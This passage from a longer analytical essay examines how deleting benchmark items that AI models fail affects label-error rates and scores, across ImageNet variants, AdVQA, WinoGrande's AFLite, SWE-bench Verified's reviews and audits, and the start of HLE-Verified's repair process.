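Neither relabeling is a perfect standard. For 86% of the images, they agree on whether the original label is right. The newer one marks 5,410 original labels as wrong, but the older one marks only 3,008 of those as wrong. Careful people also make mistakes that models' answers reveal. In an earlier trial by the same team, annotators looked again at difficult images where the answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o had conflicted with theirs, and in about half of the cases they accepted the model's answer or added it to their own.

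### What all 66 classifiers get wrong

All 66 classifiers get the same 1,892 images wrong. The newer relabeling gives a clear result for 1,833 of these, and 61% of those have a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. The older relabeling gives 69% instead of 61%.

A detector based on model confidence would have picked out mostly the same images. Guo ranked the validation images by the average probability that the 66 classifiers assigned to the original label, then took the same number from the bottom of the ranking as the screen had kept. Of these, 58% had wrong labels, and 77% were also among the images the screen had kept.

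A short formula gives the share of wrong labels among the survivors:

wrong share among survivors = π × c / f

Here π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, c is the share of wrongly labeled images that survive, and f is the share of all images that survive. If we treat the screen as a detector of wrong labels, the left side is its precision and c is its recall. The share of wrong labels rises whenever the screen discards a larger share of the valid images than of the wrongly labeled ones.

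For the 66 classifiers, π is 11.1% and f is 3.7%, so a wrong share of 61% means that c is about 21%. The survivors include about 1,120 of the 5,410 wrong labels and about 710 of the 43,500 valid images. Deleting all the survivors would remove about a fifth of the wrong labels and 1.6% of the valid images. Even a model that failed all of those valid images would gain at most 1.6 percentage points of accuracy from their removal.

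Deletion costs much more when fewer models have to fail. The last two columns of the table follow from the formula.

| Images flagged | Share of test | Wrong labels among them | Share of all wrong labels | Share of all valid images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 fails | 23.5% | 28% | 59% | 19% |
| At least 40 of 66 fail | 14.6% | 38% | 50% | 10% |
| At least 50 of 66 fail | 11.5% | 42% | 43% | 7% |
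| All 66 fail | 3.7% | 61% | 21% | 1.6% |

A builder who wants to catch half of the errors in this way has to give up about a tenth of the valid images. Across the screens, each time requiring more models to fail halved the number of remaining images, the share of wrong labels among them rose by a factor of 1.34. Each halving therefore removed about a third of the remaining wrong labels and a larger share of the remaining valid images.

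Flags become more reliable as models improve. Wrong labels account for 18% of the mistakes of AlexNet, a 2012 classifier, and 42% of the mistakes of the most accurate of the 66 classifiers. CIFAR-10 is an easier test, with only 0.8% of its labels wrong, and the strictest screens built from its best classifiers flagged between 13 and 36 images, about half of them mislabeled. On ImageNet-V2, a later collection that imitates the original ImageNet validation set, 67% of the 726 images that all 66 classifiers missed had wrong labels, compared with 12% of the whole collection. These results support automated cleaning, provided it deletes only images that many good models all miss.

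### The valid images among the failures

Of the surviving images with a clear verdict, 26% have a correct label but also show objects from other classes. A photograph of a desk might be labeled "computer mouse" and also show a keyboard and a telephone. Someone building a hard test wants correctly labeled images that show objects from only one class and that every classifier gets wrong, but only 11% of these images, or 204, fit that description.

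Guo counts the many-object images as valid because the labeled object is present. But a viewer could reasonably name another object, so the images are ambiguous in a test that accepts only one answer. Counting them as faulty raises the screen's precision from 61% to 87%. Either way, the builder can repair them by accepting any object in the picture.

Accepting any valid label seems to remove most of the difficulty of images with several labels. When Volkov and colleagues did this for images whose original label was right, GPT-5.4 scored 80.6% on those with several labels and 80.9% on those with one. The images that all 66 classifiers fail may be harder than average, but for 71% of them, at least one classifier named an object that was in the image.

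Even the 204 could arguably be dropped. An item that every model fails, or that every model passes, cannot help to rank those models. Meding and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, found that all the models they studied classified 46.0% of ImageNet's validation images correctly and that all of them failed another 11.5%, not counting label errors. Clear differences between the models appeared only after both groups were removed. DatBench, a collection of image-and-text tests, excludes items that every tested model fails.

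But an item that can't help rank today's models can still help compare later ones. According to both relabelings, 41 of the images that all 66 classifiers missed are correctly labeled and show nothing from any other ImageNet class. The 36 models not used in the screen averaged 25% on these images, and the best reached 49%. Forty-one images are too few for a precise comparison, but they separate stronger models from weaker ones.

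### How much of a rise from 22% to 44% is deserved?

Guo also built a larger verified set, starting from the 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers get wrong. The 36 other models averaged 22% on these images. Guo then kept only the images for which both relabelings agree that the labeled object is the only one from ImageNet's classes. Those 36 models averaged 44% on the 444 remaining images.

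The published figures give a rough breakdown of this rise. Of the 5,735 images, 42% have wrong labels, and these account for 48% of the models' errors. Since the models failed on 78% of all images, the mislabeled images they failed on make up about 37% of the set. They matched the wrong label on the other mislabeled images, about 5% of the set, and were marked correct. The remaining 17 points of their 22% accuracy come from the 58% of images with valid labels, so their accuracy on those images is about 30%.

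Removing the wrong labels therefore explains the rise from 22% to 30%. The other 14 points come from dropping nearly nine in ten of the images whose labels are correct according to the newer relabeling. Most of these images presumably show several objects, while on others the two relabelings differ. Guo does not report how the models would have scored on these images if any object in the picture had counted as correct, so it is unclear how much of the 14 points is inflation. On the available evidence, only the first 8 points, a little over a third of the rise, are clearly deserved.

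The selection also changed the models' ranking, with one of the 36 models moving eight places between the 5,735 images and the 444. Guo offers the smaller set as a clean and still difficult test. For that purpose, the comparison with the same models' 79% average on the whole validation set matters more than the comparison with 22%.

### Deleting errors that people have already found

Dropping repairable items inflates scores even if every flag is right. Volkov and colleagues report accuracies for each type of image, which are enough to calculate how much scores would rise if a builder dropped every mislabeled image in ImageNet. The table leaves out images that show nothing from ImageNet's classes, since they can't be repaired. Of the remaining 48,114 images, 4,150 had wrong labels.

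| Model | Original labels | Labels repaired | Mislabeled images dropped | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% | 80.8% | 3.2 points |
| SigLIP2 | 85.8% | 88.4% | 92.9% | 4.5 points |
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 96.8% | 5.4 points |

GPT-5.4 is a general model from OpenAI, SigLIP2 learned from images paired with text, and EVA-02 trained on ImageNet's labels. Most of GPT-5.4's gain from deletion is justified, but almost none of EVA-02's is. After the labels were repaired, GPT-5.4 got 44% of the formerly mislabeled images right and EVA-02 got 34%.

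EVA-02 had learned some of the label errors. It matched the original label on about 43,940 images, of which at most 42,570 were correctly labeled. So it gave the original, wrong label on at least a third of the mislabeled images. LayoutLMv3 also reproduced wrong labels on scanned documents.

### ImageNet-Hard: a screen with partial human review

*ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) draws on seven ImageNet-style collections, screened with one model, OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, which matches images with text. It includes an image only if CLIP failed on all 324 versions of it, which covered 36 sizes and nine positions. This screen was meant to exclude images that a model misses only because the object is small or off center.

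Guo zoomed in and out on the images that a ResNet-50 misclassifies in the usual central view. For 90% of the images with valid labels, at least one zoomed version produced the original label. The same happened for 78% of the images with wrong labels, presumably because a crop happened to frame a similar object. Wrongly labeled images were therefore about twice as likely as valid ones to remain misclassified in every version.

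Taesiri and colleagues knew that such a set would tend to include bad labels. They removed 295 plainly faulty images, and the first author then checked the remaining 13,630 and flagged 3,133 as ambiguous. Three students reviewed every flagged image, and 38 others reviewed 50 each. A flagged image stayed only if all three students accepted it, or if two of them and everyone in the larger group who had seen it accepted it. This rule removed 2,280 images. The team later removed another 370 from overlapping classes such as "tub" and "bathtub".

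The final set has 10,980 images, and the builders estimated that 14.7% of the labels were still wrong. Guo matched about half of the set to ImageNet's validation images and found that for 32% of those with a clear verdict, none of the answers the test accepts was correct. In the rest of the set, mostly sketches and photographs of household objects, a single annotator judged the label wrong on 41% of the images they could decide. Weighting the two parts by size gives an overall error rate of 36%.

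The review process may explain why so many errors remained. The strict rule applied only to images the first author had flagged. Of the 11,350 images left after the students' review, 92% had been approved by only one person.

Repairing these labels would change scores much less than deleting the images. The best of Guo's 103 models scored 62.5% on the matched half, and about half of its errors were on images without a correct answer. Deleting those images would raise its score to about 73%. When Guo instead corrected the answers for images that show at least one ImageNet object, the score rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. The model gained credit for 26% of its earlier errors but lost credit for 13% of its earlier successes, where its answer had matched the original label but named an object that was not in the picture.

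### ImageNet-A and AdVQA: people check every item

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) also started from images that classifiers fail, but their test set had far fewer errors. The set, ImageNet-A, uses 200 ImageNet classes that are hard to confuse with one another, and leaves out rare classes and overlapping ones such as "bee" and "honeycomb". They kept an image only if two versions of ResNet-50 misclassified it under all ten crops and never gave the true class a probability above 15%. They also capped each kind of confusion, such as a cat mistaken for a lynx, at 15 images.

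Graduate students who had memorized the classes then hand-picked clear images that each showed a single class. For dragonflies, the builders downloaded 81,413 photographs. The screen left 8,925, the cap on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the students chose 80. Across all classes, the students selected 7,500 images. The builders estimated human accuracy on these images at about 90%.

Guo's annotator checked 200 of these images and found wrong labels on 10% of the 140 they could decide (95% confidence interval 5% to 16%). That is no higher than in ImageNet as a whole, but the rate for all 200 could be anywhere from 7% to 37%, depending on how many of the 60 undecided images are mislabeled. When Guo applied a similar screen to ImageNet's own images of the 200 classes, without the hand selection, the share of wrong labels rose from 6.5% to 24%. The two image pools differ, so this is not a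 controlled comparison, but it suggests that the students removed most of the errors that the screen had collected.

In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (Sheng, Singh and colleagues, 2021), crowd workers looked at a photograph and asked questions until a leading model gave a wrong answer. They claimed to have fooled it 33,074 times. Two other workers then judged each case, with a third to break ties, and the researchers dropped about 4,500 questions because the model had been right or the question was invalid. For example, "What is the person doing?" was invalid if the picture showed several people doing different things. Ten more people then answered each remaining question or marked it as unanswerable.

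The resulting test, AdVQA, had fewer disputed answers than VQA v2, the ordinary test it was meant to replace. Guo calls an answer disputed if fewer than half of ten annotators gave it, and counted 10.5% in AdVQA and 19.2% in VQA v2. Guo had expected AdVQA to have more. Selecting questions because models fail them, without AdVQA's checks, does produce more disputed answers. Of the VQA v2 questions that six models all failed, 66% had disputed answers. One of these questions asked what a man was doing, and the official answer was "dissecting worm", which two of ten annotators had given.

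The validation step is a likely reason for AdVQA's low figure, but Guo proposed this explanation only after seeing the result. Sheng and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that workers may write more specific questions when they have to decide whether a model has failed.

### AFLite: deleting the easy items

Builders of language tests have used a milder method that deletes the easiest items instead of keeping only the ones models fail. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *WinoGrande*, a test of common sense in which a model must decide which of two people or things a sentence refers to. They worried that models were exploiting accidental patterns in the questions. In one deleted question, a monkey loves the balls and ignores the blocks because he finds them exciting. A model can match "exciting" to "loved" because both words are positive, without understanding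 the scene.

The algorithm, AFLite, works as follows, with the settings used for WinoGrande:

1. Train a language model on 6,000 of the questions and set those aside. Use the model to turn each of the other 47,000 questions into a list of numbers.
2. Train 64 simple classifiers on these lists, each on a random 10,000 questions, and have each one predict the answers to all the rest.
3. Give every question a predictability score, which is the share of these predictions that were right.
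4. Delete the 500 questions with the highest scores, as long as the scores are at least 0.75. Return to step 2, and stop when fewer than 500 questions qualify.

In the first round, AFLite leaves a given question out of the training sample about 50 times out of 64. If the classifiers answer it correctly 40 of those times, it scores 0.8 and AFLite can delete it. If they answer it correctly 30 times, it scores 0.6 and stays. A question with the wrong answer key will often score close to zero, because classifiers that have learned the task predict the other option. AFLite therefore tends to keep such questions, and their share grows as it deletes the easy ones.

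In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) found that AFLite worked as designed. On SNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, filtering cut a strong model's accuracy from 92% to 62%, while people still did well. In one artificial data set, AFLite even removed most of the false labels that the researchers had planted. But they had planted them among points with an artificial giveaway feature, which presumably made the false labels predictable, and ordinary labeling mistakes need not have such a feature.

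Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, adapted AFLite to filter only test items and repeated the filtering with 18 language models of different strength. Five annotators labeled each item in two of their tests, SNLI and the similar MNLI, and the official answer needed at least three votes. Across the full MNLI test, an average of 88.5% of annotators chose the official answer. The average was 87% among the items left after filtering with the weakest model, and 73% after filtering with the strongest.

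The official answer to each item received three, four or five of the five votes, or 60%, 80% or 100%. An average as low as 73% is possible only if at least a third of the items split three to two. On the full test, at most 29% of items can have split that way, and the share is probably lower.

Phang and colleagues say that low agreement on the remaining items may mean that the items are difficult enough for careless annotators to make mistakes, that they are ambiguous, or that their labels are wrong, and the votes do not show which. They suggest collecting more votes on such items and asking models to predict how people's answers are distributed.

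Filtering also penalized the model used as the filter. All but the weakest models fell several places when the filter used the same underlying model, and none rose. Similarly, on AdVQA, the model that the workers had tried to fool scored 10%, while a copy trained from a different random starting point scored 27%, about the same as other models. Automated cleaning has the opposite effect and favors the model that does it. On MNLI and SNLI, the rankings also varied greatly with which strong model did the filtering. Part of this variation was noise, because with the strongest filter every model scored between about 35% and 45% on MNLI, where random guessing gives 33%.

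### Running a cleaner on these test sets

A detector that flags every disagreement with the answer key would delete most of a test made of items that models fail. The table shows the results for different models used as the detector. The last column is calculated with the formula for the wrong share, on the generous assumption that the detector flags every faulty item.

| Test set | Model used as detector | Items flagged | Faulty or disputed items | Highest possible precision |
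|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Hard | CLIP ViT-L/14, which built the test | 98% | 36% | 37% |
| ImageNet-Hard | EfficientNet-L2, best of those first tested | 61% | 36% | 59% |
| ImageNet-A | DenseNet-121, an older classifier | 98% | 10% | 10% |
| ImageNet-A | Best of the 103 classifiers in 2026 | 8.5% | 10% | 100% |
| AdVQA | VisualBERT, an image-and-text model | 72% | 10.5% | 15% |

A builder who used DenseNet-121 to detect label errors in 2019 would have deleted almost all of ImageNet-A, even though nine in ten of its labels were probably right. Seven years later, the best classifier agrees with 91.5% of the labels. So the great majority of these images were valid hard items, and researchers used them to measure several years of progress.

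Flags are more selective when two models must agree. Volkov and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and a version of SigLIP2 gave the same answer on 3,541 ImageNet-A images, and that this answer contradicted the label on 14.8% of them, or about 524. The two models agree on a wrong answer for 2.6% of ordinary ImageNet images of the same classes, a rate that would account for about 91 of the 524. The researchers take the other 433 as a lower limit on the number of wrong labels, which assumes that the models share mistakes no more often on ImageNet-A than on ordinary images. But ImageNet-A's builders chose its images because they mislead classifiers, so shared mistakes are probably more common there, and deleting all 524 could remove more than 91 valid images.

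Language models that inspect each image and label can fail in the opposite way, by missing wrong labels. Guo had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol review samples of both image tests, and counted a label as wrong only if both models rejected it. On the parts of ImageNet-Hard that do not come from ImageNet, the annotator agreed with 84% of their joint rejections, and the models found 65% of the wrong labels. On ImageNet-A, they found only one of the 14 labels that the annotator had judged wrong. The students had probably already removed the obvious errors, leaving mostly subtle ones.

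In all the tests that came out well, people checked every item for validity instead of relying only on a model's failure. They did this after the model had failed for ImageNet-A and AdVQA, and before the AFLite filter ran for WinoGrande. Three workers tried each WinoGrande question, and the builders discarded the 32% that most of the three got wrong, found ambiguous, or could answer from word associations alone. People scored 94% on the final WinoGrande test even though AFLite had removed about three-quarters of the questions it processed.

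Human checking also has drawbacks. The WinoGrande rule discards a question if two of three workers get it wrong, so it may have removed some valid questions that people find hard. Hand selection is also slow. "Natural Adversarial Examples", the paper that introduced ImageNet-A, says that with more time its team could have chosen hundreds more dragonfly images from the shortlist.

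## SWE-bench Verified, where one reviewer's objection removed a task

SWE-bench Verified, long the standard test of AI coding agents, came from a human screening with a stricter rule than WinoGrande's. A task was removed if any one of its three reviewers objected.

### How a task is scored

SWE-bench takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from a resolved issue, which is a user's bug report or feature request. The agent receives the issue's text and the code as it stood before the fix, and edits the code. The grader then runs unit tests that the agent has not seen. Some of these tests failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, so they check whether the agent has solved the problem. The rest passed both before and after, and check that the agent has broken nothing else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

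The developers wrote the new unit tests to check their own fix, so the tests can fail other fixes that work. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that a function ignored one of its settings and asked whether they were missing something. The unit test requires a warning whose exact wording the developers chose later, in a discussion the agent cannot see, so an agent could make the setting work and still fail.

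### Three reviewers and the highest severity

OpenAI used SWE-bench to track how well its models could work autonomously, an ability it treats as a possible source of catastrophic risk. It worried that faulty tasks made the models look weaker than they were. In 2024 it had 93 Python developers review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three reviewers for each. They rated from 0 to 3 how unclear the issue was and how likely the unit tests were to reject valid solutions. They also estimated how long an experienced engineer would take to fix the issue, and could report any other major problem with the task.

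People made all of these judgments, and only the removal rule was mechanical. For each question, OpenAI took the highest of the three ratings and removed the task if that rating was 2 or 3. It also removed the task if any reviewer reported another major problem. A task that two reviewers considered perfect was therefore removed if the third gave it a 2.

The rule removed 68.3% of the tasks. At least one reviewer objected to the description in 38.3% of tasks and to the unit tests in 61.1%. OpenAI called the filter "likely to be overzealous" but argued that reviewers easily overlook faults, and it preferred losing good tasks to keeping bad ones.

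An invented example illustrates the rule's benefits and drawbacks. Suppose reviewers judge independently, and each objects to 60% of faulty tasks, 10% of valid short tasks and 25% of valid long tasks, which give reviewers more to dispute.

| Invented tasks | One reviewer objects | Removed after any objection | Removed by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 60% | 94% | 65% |
| Valid, short | 10% | 27% | 3% |
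| Valid, long | 25% | 58% | 16% |

The any-objection rule catches nearly all the faulty tasks, while a majority vote catches only two-thirds of them. But the any-objection rule also removes more than half of the valid long tasks, so even a modest tendency among reviewers to object to long tasks changes the test a lot.

Reviewers for other benchmarks have settled disagreements by discussion. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), which covers seven other programming languages, had two reviewers compare their ratings and agree on a final one, and kept 1,632 of 2,456 tasks. *MobileDev-Bench* (2026) applied the Verified criteria to mobile apps and excluded only 24.8% of its tasks. The benchmarks' tasks differ too much for these figures to isolate the effect of letting one reviewer's objection remove a task.

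### Long tasks rarely survived

OpenAI reports that 77.8% of the original tasks would take less than an hour, which leaves about 377 longer ones. The final set has 45 of these. The builders kept as many long tasks as they could and then drew shorter ones at random to reach 500, so 45 should be all the long tasks that passed. About 539 tasks passed in total, so about 494 of them were short.

| Estimated time | Tasks reviewed | Passed | Survival | In the final 500 |
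|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under an hour | about 1,322 | about 494 | 37% | 455 |
| Over an hour | about 377 | 45 | 12% | 45 |

Long tasks fell from 22% to 9% of the test because they passed review less often than short ones. If they had passed at the same rate, about 141 would have remained.

The individual reviews, which OpenAI also released, show the same pattern. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) uses the tasks on which all three reviewers agreed. The developers' own fix averaged 78 changed lines where all three found the unit tests inadequate and 14 where they found them adequate. It averaged 74 lines where all three found the description unclear and 26 where they found it clear. The length of a fix is a reasonable sign of difficulty. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) found that fixes in the final set averaged 5 lines for tasks rated under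 15 minutes, 14 lines for those rated up to an hour, and 50 lines for those rated one to four hours.

Long tasks may simply be faulty more often, since a large fix introduces more new names and messages that a unit test can require. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to check the description and unit tests of every task in the final set. They counted a task as overspecified, meaning that its tests require something the description doesn't specify, only if both models flagged it. This applied to 13% of the tasks rated under 15 minutes, 25% of those rated up to an hour, and 58% of the 45 long ones. If long tasks were still faulty that often after the screening, the reviewers had good reason to reject many of the long tasks they removed. So part of the gap between 12% and 37% is justified, though the published figures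 don't show how much.

### How many objections came from one person?

The reviewers often disagreed. Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, measured the reviewers' agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and found 0.41 for the unit tests and 0.21 to 0.24 for the descriptions. Their own team of seven reviewed 840 similar tasks and met weekly to discuss conflicts, but its agreement never reached 0.67, the usual minimum for reliable labels.

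Most flags were not unanimous. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* reports that all three reviewers objected to the unit tests in 321 of the roughly 1,038 tasks flagged for that reason, and to the description in 61 of about 651. We can roughly estimate how many flags came from a single reviewer from these counts and the agreement scores. We know how many tasks drew no objection and how many drew three, and only one division of the rest between one and two objections fits a given agreement score. Allowing for rounding, a single reviewer accounts for about 350 to 440 of the flags on unit tests and 400 to 460 of those on descriptions. Fewer tasks were removed because of one reviewer alone, since different reviewers sometimes objected to different parts of the same task.

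Language models do not reproduce most of these objections either. In *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), a model given the same criteria identified only 24% of the tasks that reviewers had flagged as unclear, and 40% with a better prompt.

A lone objection can still be right, because the reviewers were not necessarily experts in the project and one may have noticed a mismatch that the others missed. Aggarwal and Hu's two models provide some confirmation for the unanimous cases, as they also rejected 104 of 112 excluded tasks whose unit tests all three reviewers had faulted. Nobody has published a similar check of tasks that only one reviewer faulted, which are the tasks where the any-objection rule and a majority vote differ.

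### Does the rise in scores show that the removed tasks were impossible?

GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, solved 16% of the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI conceded that an easier mix of tasks might explain part of the rise, but it also found that scores rose within bands of estimated difficulty. A shift toward easy tasks alone would have left those scores unchanged, so the result is consistent with the screening having removed impossible tasks from every band.

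The argument is right that the mix explains only part of the rise. One can check this with a difficulty-weighted score, which gives each band its share of the original test instead of its share of the cleaned one:

weighted score = 0.778 × (share of short tasks solved) + 0.222 × (share of long tasks solved)

Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives results by time band for 88 models. It omits GPT-4o but includes OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B, which scored almost the same, at 33.6%. That model solved 35.7% of the short tasks and 13.3% of the long ones, so it would score 30.7% with the original sample's share of long tasks. Removing long tasks therefore accounts for about 3 of the 17 points that GPT-4o gained. The balance between tasks under 15 minutes and those up to an hour may also have shifted. Even if the original sample had no tasks under 15 minutes beyond the 194 in the final set, the whole change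 in mix would explain only about 7 points, so at least 10 must come from higher scores within the bands.

However, higher scores within a band do not prove that the removed tasks were impossible. A band such as "15 minutes to an hour" includes easier and harder tasks. Suppose it has 50 tasks that a model solves 40% of the time and 50 that it solves 10% of the time, so the average is 25%. If reviewers' objections remove 25 of the easier tasks and 40 of the harder ones, the average rises to 31%, even if every removed task was valid.

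GPT-4o's two scores also show that many of the removed tasks were possible. The tasks that passed review made up 31.7% of the total, and at a success rate of 33.2% they contributed 10.5 points to the original score. If the two runs are comparable, the other 5.5 points came from the removed tasks, which means GPT-4o solved about 8% of them. About a third of the tasks it solved were among those removed. Some of these successes may have been lucky guesses or recall of the published fix, but they still show that the tasks could be solved.

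The comparison within bands is weak evidence for long tasks. OpenAI says the effect was clearest in the two easiest bands, which have the most tasks. A model at GPT-4o's level solves about 6 of the 45 long tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for that rate is 6% to 26%.

### Weighting the scores of newer models

The same formula shows how much the shortage of long tasks affects comparisons between models. These weighted scores use Vals AI's results.

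| Model | Ordinary score | Short tasks | Long tasks | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 97.6% | 91% | 96.2% |
| Inkling Small | 82.2% | 86.2% | 42% | 76.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.6% | 80.0% | 76% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.8% | 79.6% | 38% | 70.3% |
| GPT OSS 120B | 33.6% | 35.7% | 13% | 30.7% |

Inkling Small scores 2.6 points higher than Claude Sonnet 5 on the ordinary score but 2.6 points lower on the weighted one, because Sonnet solved 34 of the long tasks and Inkling only 19. The weighting makes little difference for the strongest model.

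A builder who publishes all three scores can separate the two effects of cleaning. The ordinary score minus the weighted score is the effect of the easier mix. The weighted score minus the original score is the effect within difficulty bands, which combines removing faulty tasks with any tendency to keep the easier valid ones.

Weighting also has drawbacks. Each long task now moves the score by 0.49 points instead of 0.2, so chance and any fault in the task have a larger effect. Aggarwal and Hu's models flagged 26 of the 45, which is a reason to repair those tasks before giving them extra weight. The formula also treats the 45 as typical of the original 377, although they were kept because no reviewer seriously faulted their description or unit tests. If most of the missing tasks could not have been repaired, 22% is too large a target for the long tasks' share of the score.

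The time estimates are also rough. Brand and Denain cite a small trial in which engineers needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes for four tasks rated under 15 minutes. Unclear descriptions should not have inflated the estimates, though, because OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* told reviewers to assume that someone had clarified the requirements of any issue too ambiguous to solve.

### The 2026 audit

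The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting further gains. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

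They found serious faults in 82 tasks, or 59.4%. In 49 of these, the unit tests required details of one particular solution, in 26 they checked for functions that were not in the description, and 7 had other faults. One description from the mathematics library SymPy covers only one bug, but the developers had fixed three at once, and the unit tests check all three fixes.

All three original reviewers had passed each of these 82 tasks. Oversights this frequent support OpenAI's case for acting on a single objection, since a majority vote would have let through even more faulty tasks.

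The audit found no fault in the other 56 tasks. Used to detect faulty tasks, o3's failures had a precision of 59%, close to the 61% for ImageNet pictures that all 66 of Guo's classifiers got wrong. A model that solved everything except the 138 audited tasks would score 72.4% on the full set, 86.6% if the builder dropped only the 82 faulty tasks, and 100% if the builder dropped all 138. Nearly half of the rise from 72.4% to 100% would come from deleting tasks in which six engineers had found nothing wrong.

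Later models solved most of the 56 tasks. As of September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had failed only 15 tasks in the whole set, so it must have solved at least 41 of these. Like the photographs in ImageNet-A, the tasks stopped being hard with the next generation of models, though those models may have been helped by memory of the published fixes.

The number of faults found also depends on who looks for them. In 2025, Brand and Denain examined 40 of the 85 tasks that the five leading agents had all failed and judged 14 of them (35%) invalid, even though they deliberately applied a strict standard. They estimated the error rate of the whole set at 5% to 10%, but the 82 tasks that OpenAI's audit found faulty already make up 16% of the set.

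OpenAI recommended replacing Verified with a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice after a second audit found about 30% of Pro's tasks broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. This time five engineers reviewed each suspect task, and disagreements led to further review instead of automatically deciding the outcome.

### Repairing the unit tests

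Many of the overspecified tasks could have stayed in the benchmark. Aggarwal and Hu asked Claude Opus 5.5 to loosen the unit tests of 108 flagged tasks to accept other reasonable solutions. The new tests still had to reject the unfixed code and accept both the developers' fix and solutions that had passed before. The model produced usable repairs for 93 tasks. The researchers then regraded 2,186 failed solutions from 30 leading agents, and 61% passed.

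Loosening any test lets more solutions through, including wrong ones. When the researchers forced the model to loosen unit tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the solutions that had failed now passed. In four of the five such tasks they inspected, the newly accepted solutions fixed the reported case but missed a related one. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of regraded solutions that deserved credit.

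Deleting all 117 flagged tasks would inflate scores by an estimated minimum of 4 points compared with repairing them. The 30 agents solved an average of 88% of the unflagged tasks and 31% of the flagged ones, or about 75% overall. Deletion would raise the overall average to 88%. After repair, the agents would solve up to 69% of the flagged tasks, raising the overall average to at most 84%. Deletion would also leave 19 long tasks among the remaining 383.

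Unit tests can also be too lenient, and loosening them makes that fault worse. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compared the automatic grader with the decisions of project maintainers, the people who approve changes to the code. The maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 points lower. Maintainers may reject working code for its style, so not all of the gap reflects wrong solutions. The 2024 reviewers had no separate rating for lenient tests, only a general question about other problems, so the screening was better suited to removing tasks that lowered scores than tasks that raised them.

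### Solving tasks that should be nearly impossible

If the 82 faulty tasks were unsolvable, no model could score above 83.6%. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%, so it solved at least 67 of them.

OpenAI had noticed the same thing in its own model when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a new setting called "edit_only" that is not in the task description. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added a setting of that name around version 4.1. Django's code and release notes are public, and the model had evidently seen them in training.

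OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the set. Each of the three could reproduce the developers' fix or details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because models that had seen the tasks were more likely to pass.

The faulty tasks were useless for measuring skill, but they helped reveal that the models had seen the answers. Deleting them in 2024 would have improved the scores and removed this evidence. A builder can instead leave such tasks out of the score and report them separately. An agent may also pass by guessing the missing detail or inferring it from the surrounding code, so a pass does not prove memorization. Aggarwal and Hu propose distinguishing these cases by asking models for the unstated details with and without access to the code, and by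 comparing models released at different times.

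## Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, where most faulty questions were repaired

In 2026, the teams that cleaned Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, two very hard question sets, repaired most of the faulty questions. One team also published the questions it could not settle. By contrast, the builders of SWE-bench Verified removed about two-thirds of the tasks they reviewed.

### Why Humanity's Last Exam had so many faults

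Epoch AI, a research organization that runs and tracks benchmarks, describes Humanity's Last Exam as 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote them, competing for a $500,000 prize pool.

According to AI World, the organizers of Humanity's Last Exam screened for questions that AI models failed and told reviewers to spend no more than five minutes on the reasoning behind each answer. Selecting questions that models fail also selects questions with wrong answer keys, as happened on ImageNet.

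The research group FutureHouse later checked the biology and chemistry questions and found that about 29% had wrong or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of Humanity's Last Exam questions are wrong or misleading*. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

### Screening, eight attempts and two repairs

A team at the Chinese company Alibaba took on the whole exam. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, describe a process with two stages. The first looks for questions that are usable as they stand:

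1. Outside specialists judge the question, the answer and the worked solution separately.
2. Several leading models attempt the question, with eight attempts sampled, and the team compares their final answers with the key.
3. Internal experts weigh both kinds of evidence. They accept a question unchanged only if they have positive grounds to think that the question and the answer are sound.

The second stage tries to repair the rest:

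4. Two outside teams independently propose corrections to the question, the solution and the answer, in that order. Models may add proposals of their own.
5. Internal experts choose or combine the proposals, making as few edits as possible and preserving what the question was supposed to test. If they still can't settle the matter, they label the question uncertain.

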